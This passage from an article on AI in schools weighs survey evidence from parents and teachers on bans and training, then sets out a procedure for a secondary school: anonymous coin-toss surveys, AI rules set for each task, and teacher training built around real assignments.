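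Her organisation's survey of 1,528 parents supports her position less clearly than the article's headline suggests. In the survey, 77% wanted schools to teach students to use AI tools effectively, but 71% supported banning students from using chatbots throughout the school day, so at least 48% must have supported both. Perhaps these parents want teachers to demonstrate AI without giving every child an account, or perhaps they agreed with any proposal that sounded careful.

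The case for banning AI is much stronger for eight-year-olds than for the 16- to 18-year-olds in Epson's survey. Most primary children have little to lose from waiting a year. Older students probably already use AI every week, and a ban would leave their schools with the same homework problem and fewer chances to discuss it. If Los Angeles wants to learn from its moratorium, it should measure how well students work without AI before and after it. Without similar schools that kept AI for comparison, this would give only a rough estimate of the moratorium's effect.

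### How much training teachers want, and whether it works

In Epson's survey, 82% of respondents wanted more training in overseeing students' use of AI, and 78% wanted help with their own use of it. Bitkom's *Lehrkräfte geben sich gute Noten* (2026) found that only about a quarter of teachers in Germany want to take training on AI, although nearly a third fear they can't keep up with technological progress.

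Bitkom's lower figure is close to the OECD's for teachers with a high need for AI training. It is easier to want more training than to give up an afternoon for a course. But 78% of German teachers in Bitkom's August results wanted regular training on digital topics to be compulsory. Many may be willing to attend if the school sets aside the time, but not if they have to add it to a full week. In Forsa's survey, 78% said they couldn't study AI rules on top of their normal duties.

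American teachers also report a lack of training. In a 2026 survey by the teachers' organisation Educators for Excellence, which Rubin cites, 37% said they had received adequate training for their own use of AI. Fewer than a quarter said the same about helping students use it, and 43% had received no training for that. Schools seem to begin with teachers' own use, which is the easier subject. A course on writing prompts may save a teacher time on worksheets, but it won't help her decide whether students may use a chatbot to outline an essay.

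There is little evidence that AI training changes what happens in class. Forsa found that 78% of teachers who used AI several times a week felt confident with it, compared with 24% of those who used it about once a month or less. But teachers who are already confident may use it more. In the English trial in which ChatGPT saved science teachers time, the teachers also received a guide. The trial therefore shows that access and advice together can change how teachers prepare, but not how much the advice contributed.

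Research on teacher training in general suggests that gains are likely to be modest. In a 2021 review for England's Education Endowment Foundation, Sam Sims and colleagues combined 104 randomised trials and found that training raised students' test scores by about 0.05 standard deviations on average, which would move a student in the middle of a group of 100 up about two places. Programmes did better when they combined new knowledge with goals, practice and follow-up. A single talk on AI by a visiting expert has few of these features.

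### A procedure for one school

A secondary school with 800 students, 60 teachers and no agreed policy can make a start within a term. The German surveys show where such efforts tend to fail.

To find out how students and staff use AI, the school should ask each year group whether, in the past week, they used it to explain something, check an answer, or produce work they handed in. It should also ask teachers which tools they use and what information about students they enter. The usual mistake is to ask a general question, such as "Do you use AI?", which groups a student who asks for hints with one who copies essays.

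Students may also lie if they expect punishment. An anonymous form helps, and for the most sensitive question the school can use a coin. Each student tosses one in private, answers yes if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what a yes means for any one student, but the school can work out the total. If *y* is the share who say yes, the share who really handed in AI work is

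2 × *y* − 1.

If 60% say yes, the estimate is 20%. With all 800 students taking part, the coins add an error of about six points either way. In a class of 30, the error would be over 30 points, so the method works for a whole school but not for one teacher's class.

Schools should set AI rules by task, with each department deciding what students are meant to practise in each of next month's assignments. AI can then help with the rest of the work.

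| Task | What it should practise | Rule on AI | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equations at home | Solving equations | Hints and checking only | Two similar equations in class |
| Graded history essay | Choosing evidence and arguing | Finding sources, with acknowledgement | One section written in class |
| Learning vocabulary | Recalling words | AI may test the student | Short weekly quiz |
| Finding errors in a chatbot's answer | Judging information | Required, on a school account | Student explains each error |

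Schools often fail here by writing one long document for the whole school. Among German teachers who had studied at least one set of AI rules, only 38% found the rules practical, and 28% admitted to sometimes ignoring them. *Trendmonitor Spezial*, a study for the Deutsche Telekom Stiftung, which also commissioned Forsa's survey, recommends rules that work in everyday school life, based on interviews with school leaders and teachers. A one-line rule at the top of each assignment is more likely to work that way than a 20-page document on the school website.

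**Schools should provide a tool or say that there isn't one.** If a task requires AI, every student needs access to it, and the school has to check the tool's age limits and privacy terms. If schools don't do this, teachers turn to private accounts and may paste in students' names and marks. A school that can't afford licences can have the teacher show one chatbot on the classroom screen, which is enough for the last task in the table.

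**Schools should train teachers on their own assignments.** Three two-hour sessions for 60 teachers take 360 working hours, so they should replace other meetings. In the first session, teachers can give next month's homework to a chatbot and see which tasks it completes. They can then rewrite those tasks, try the new versions in class, and compare results at the next session. The most common mistake is to offer a voluntary course after school, which attracts the teachers who already know most. The training should cover exams, where the teachers Forsa surveyed felt least confident, and the school should keep a short record of it for Article 4.

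The school should review the results on a fixed date. After two terms, it can repeat the questionnaire and compare students' supervised work with earlier classes' work on similar tasks. It should also ask teachers which rules they have stopped enforcing, then drop those rules or find a way to check them. Schools tend to measure what is easy to count, such as licences bought and courses attended. If all 60 teachers have been trained but just as many students still hand in work they can't explain, the school should change the assignments before it buys another course.
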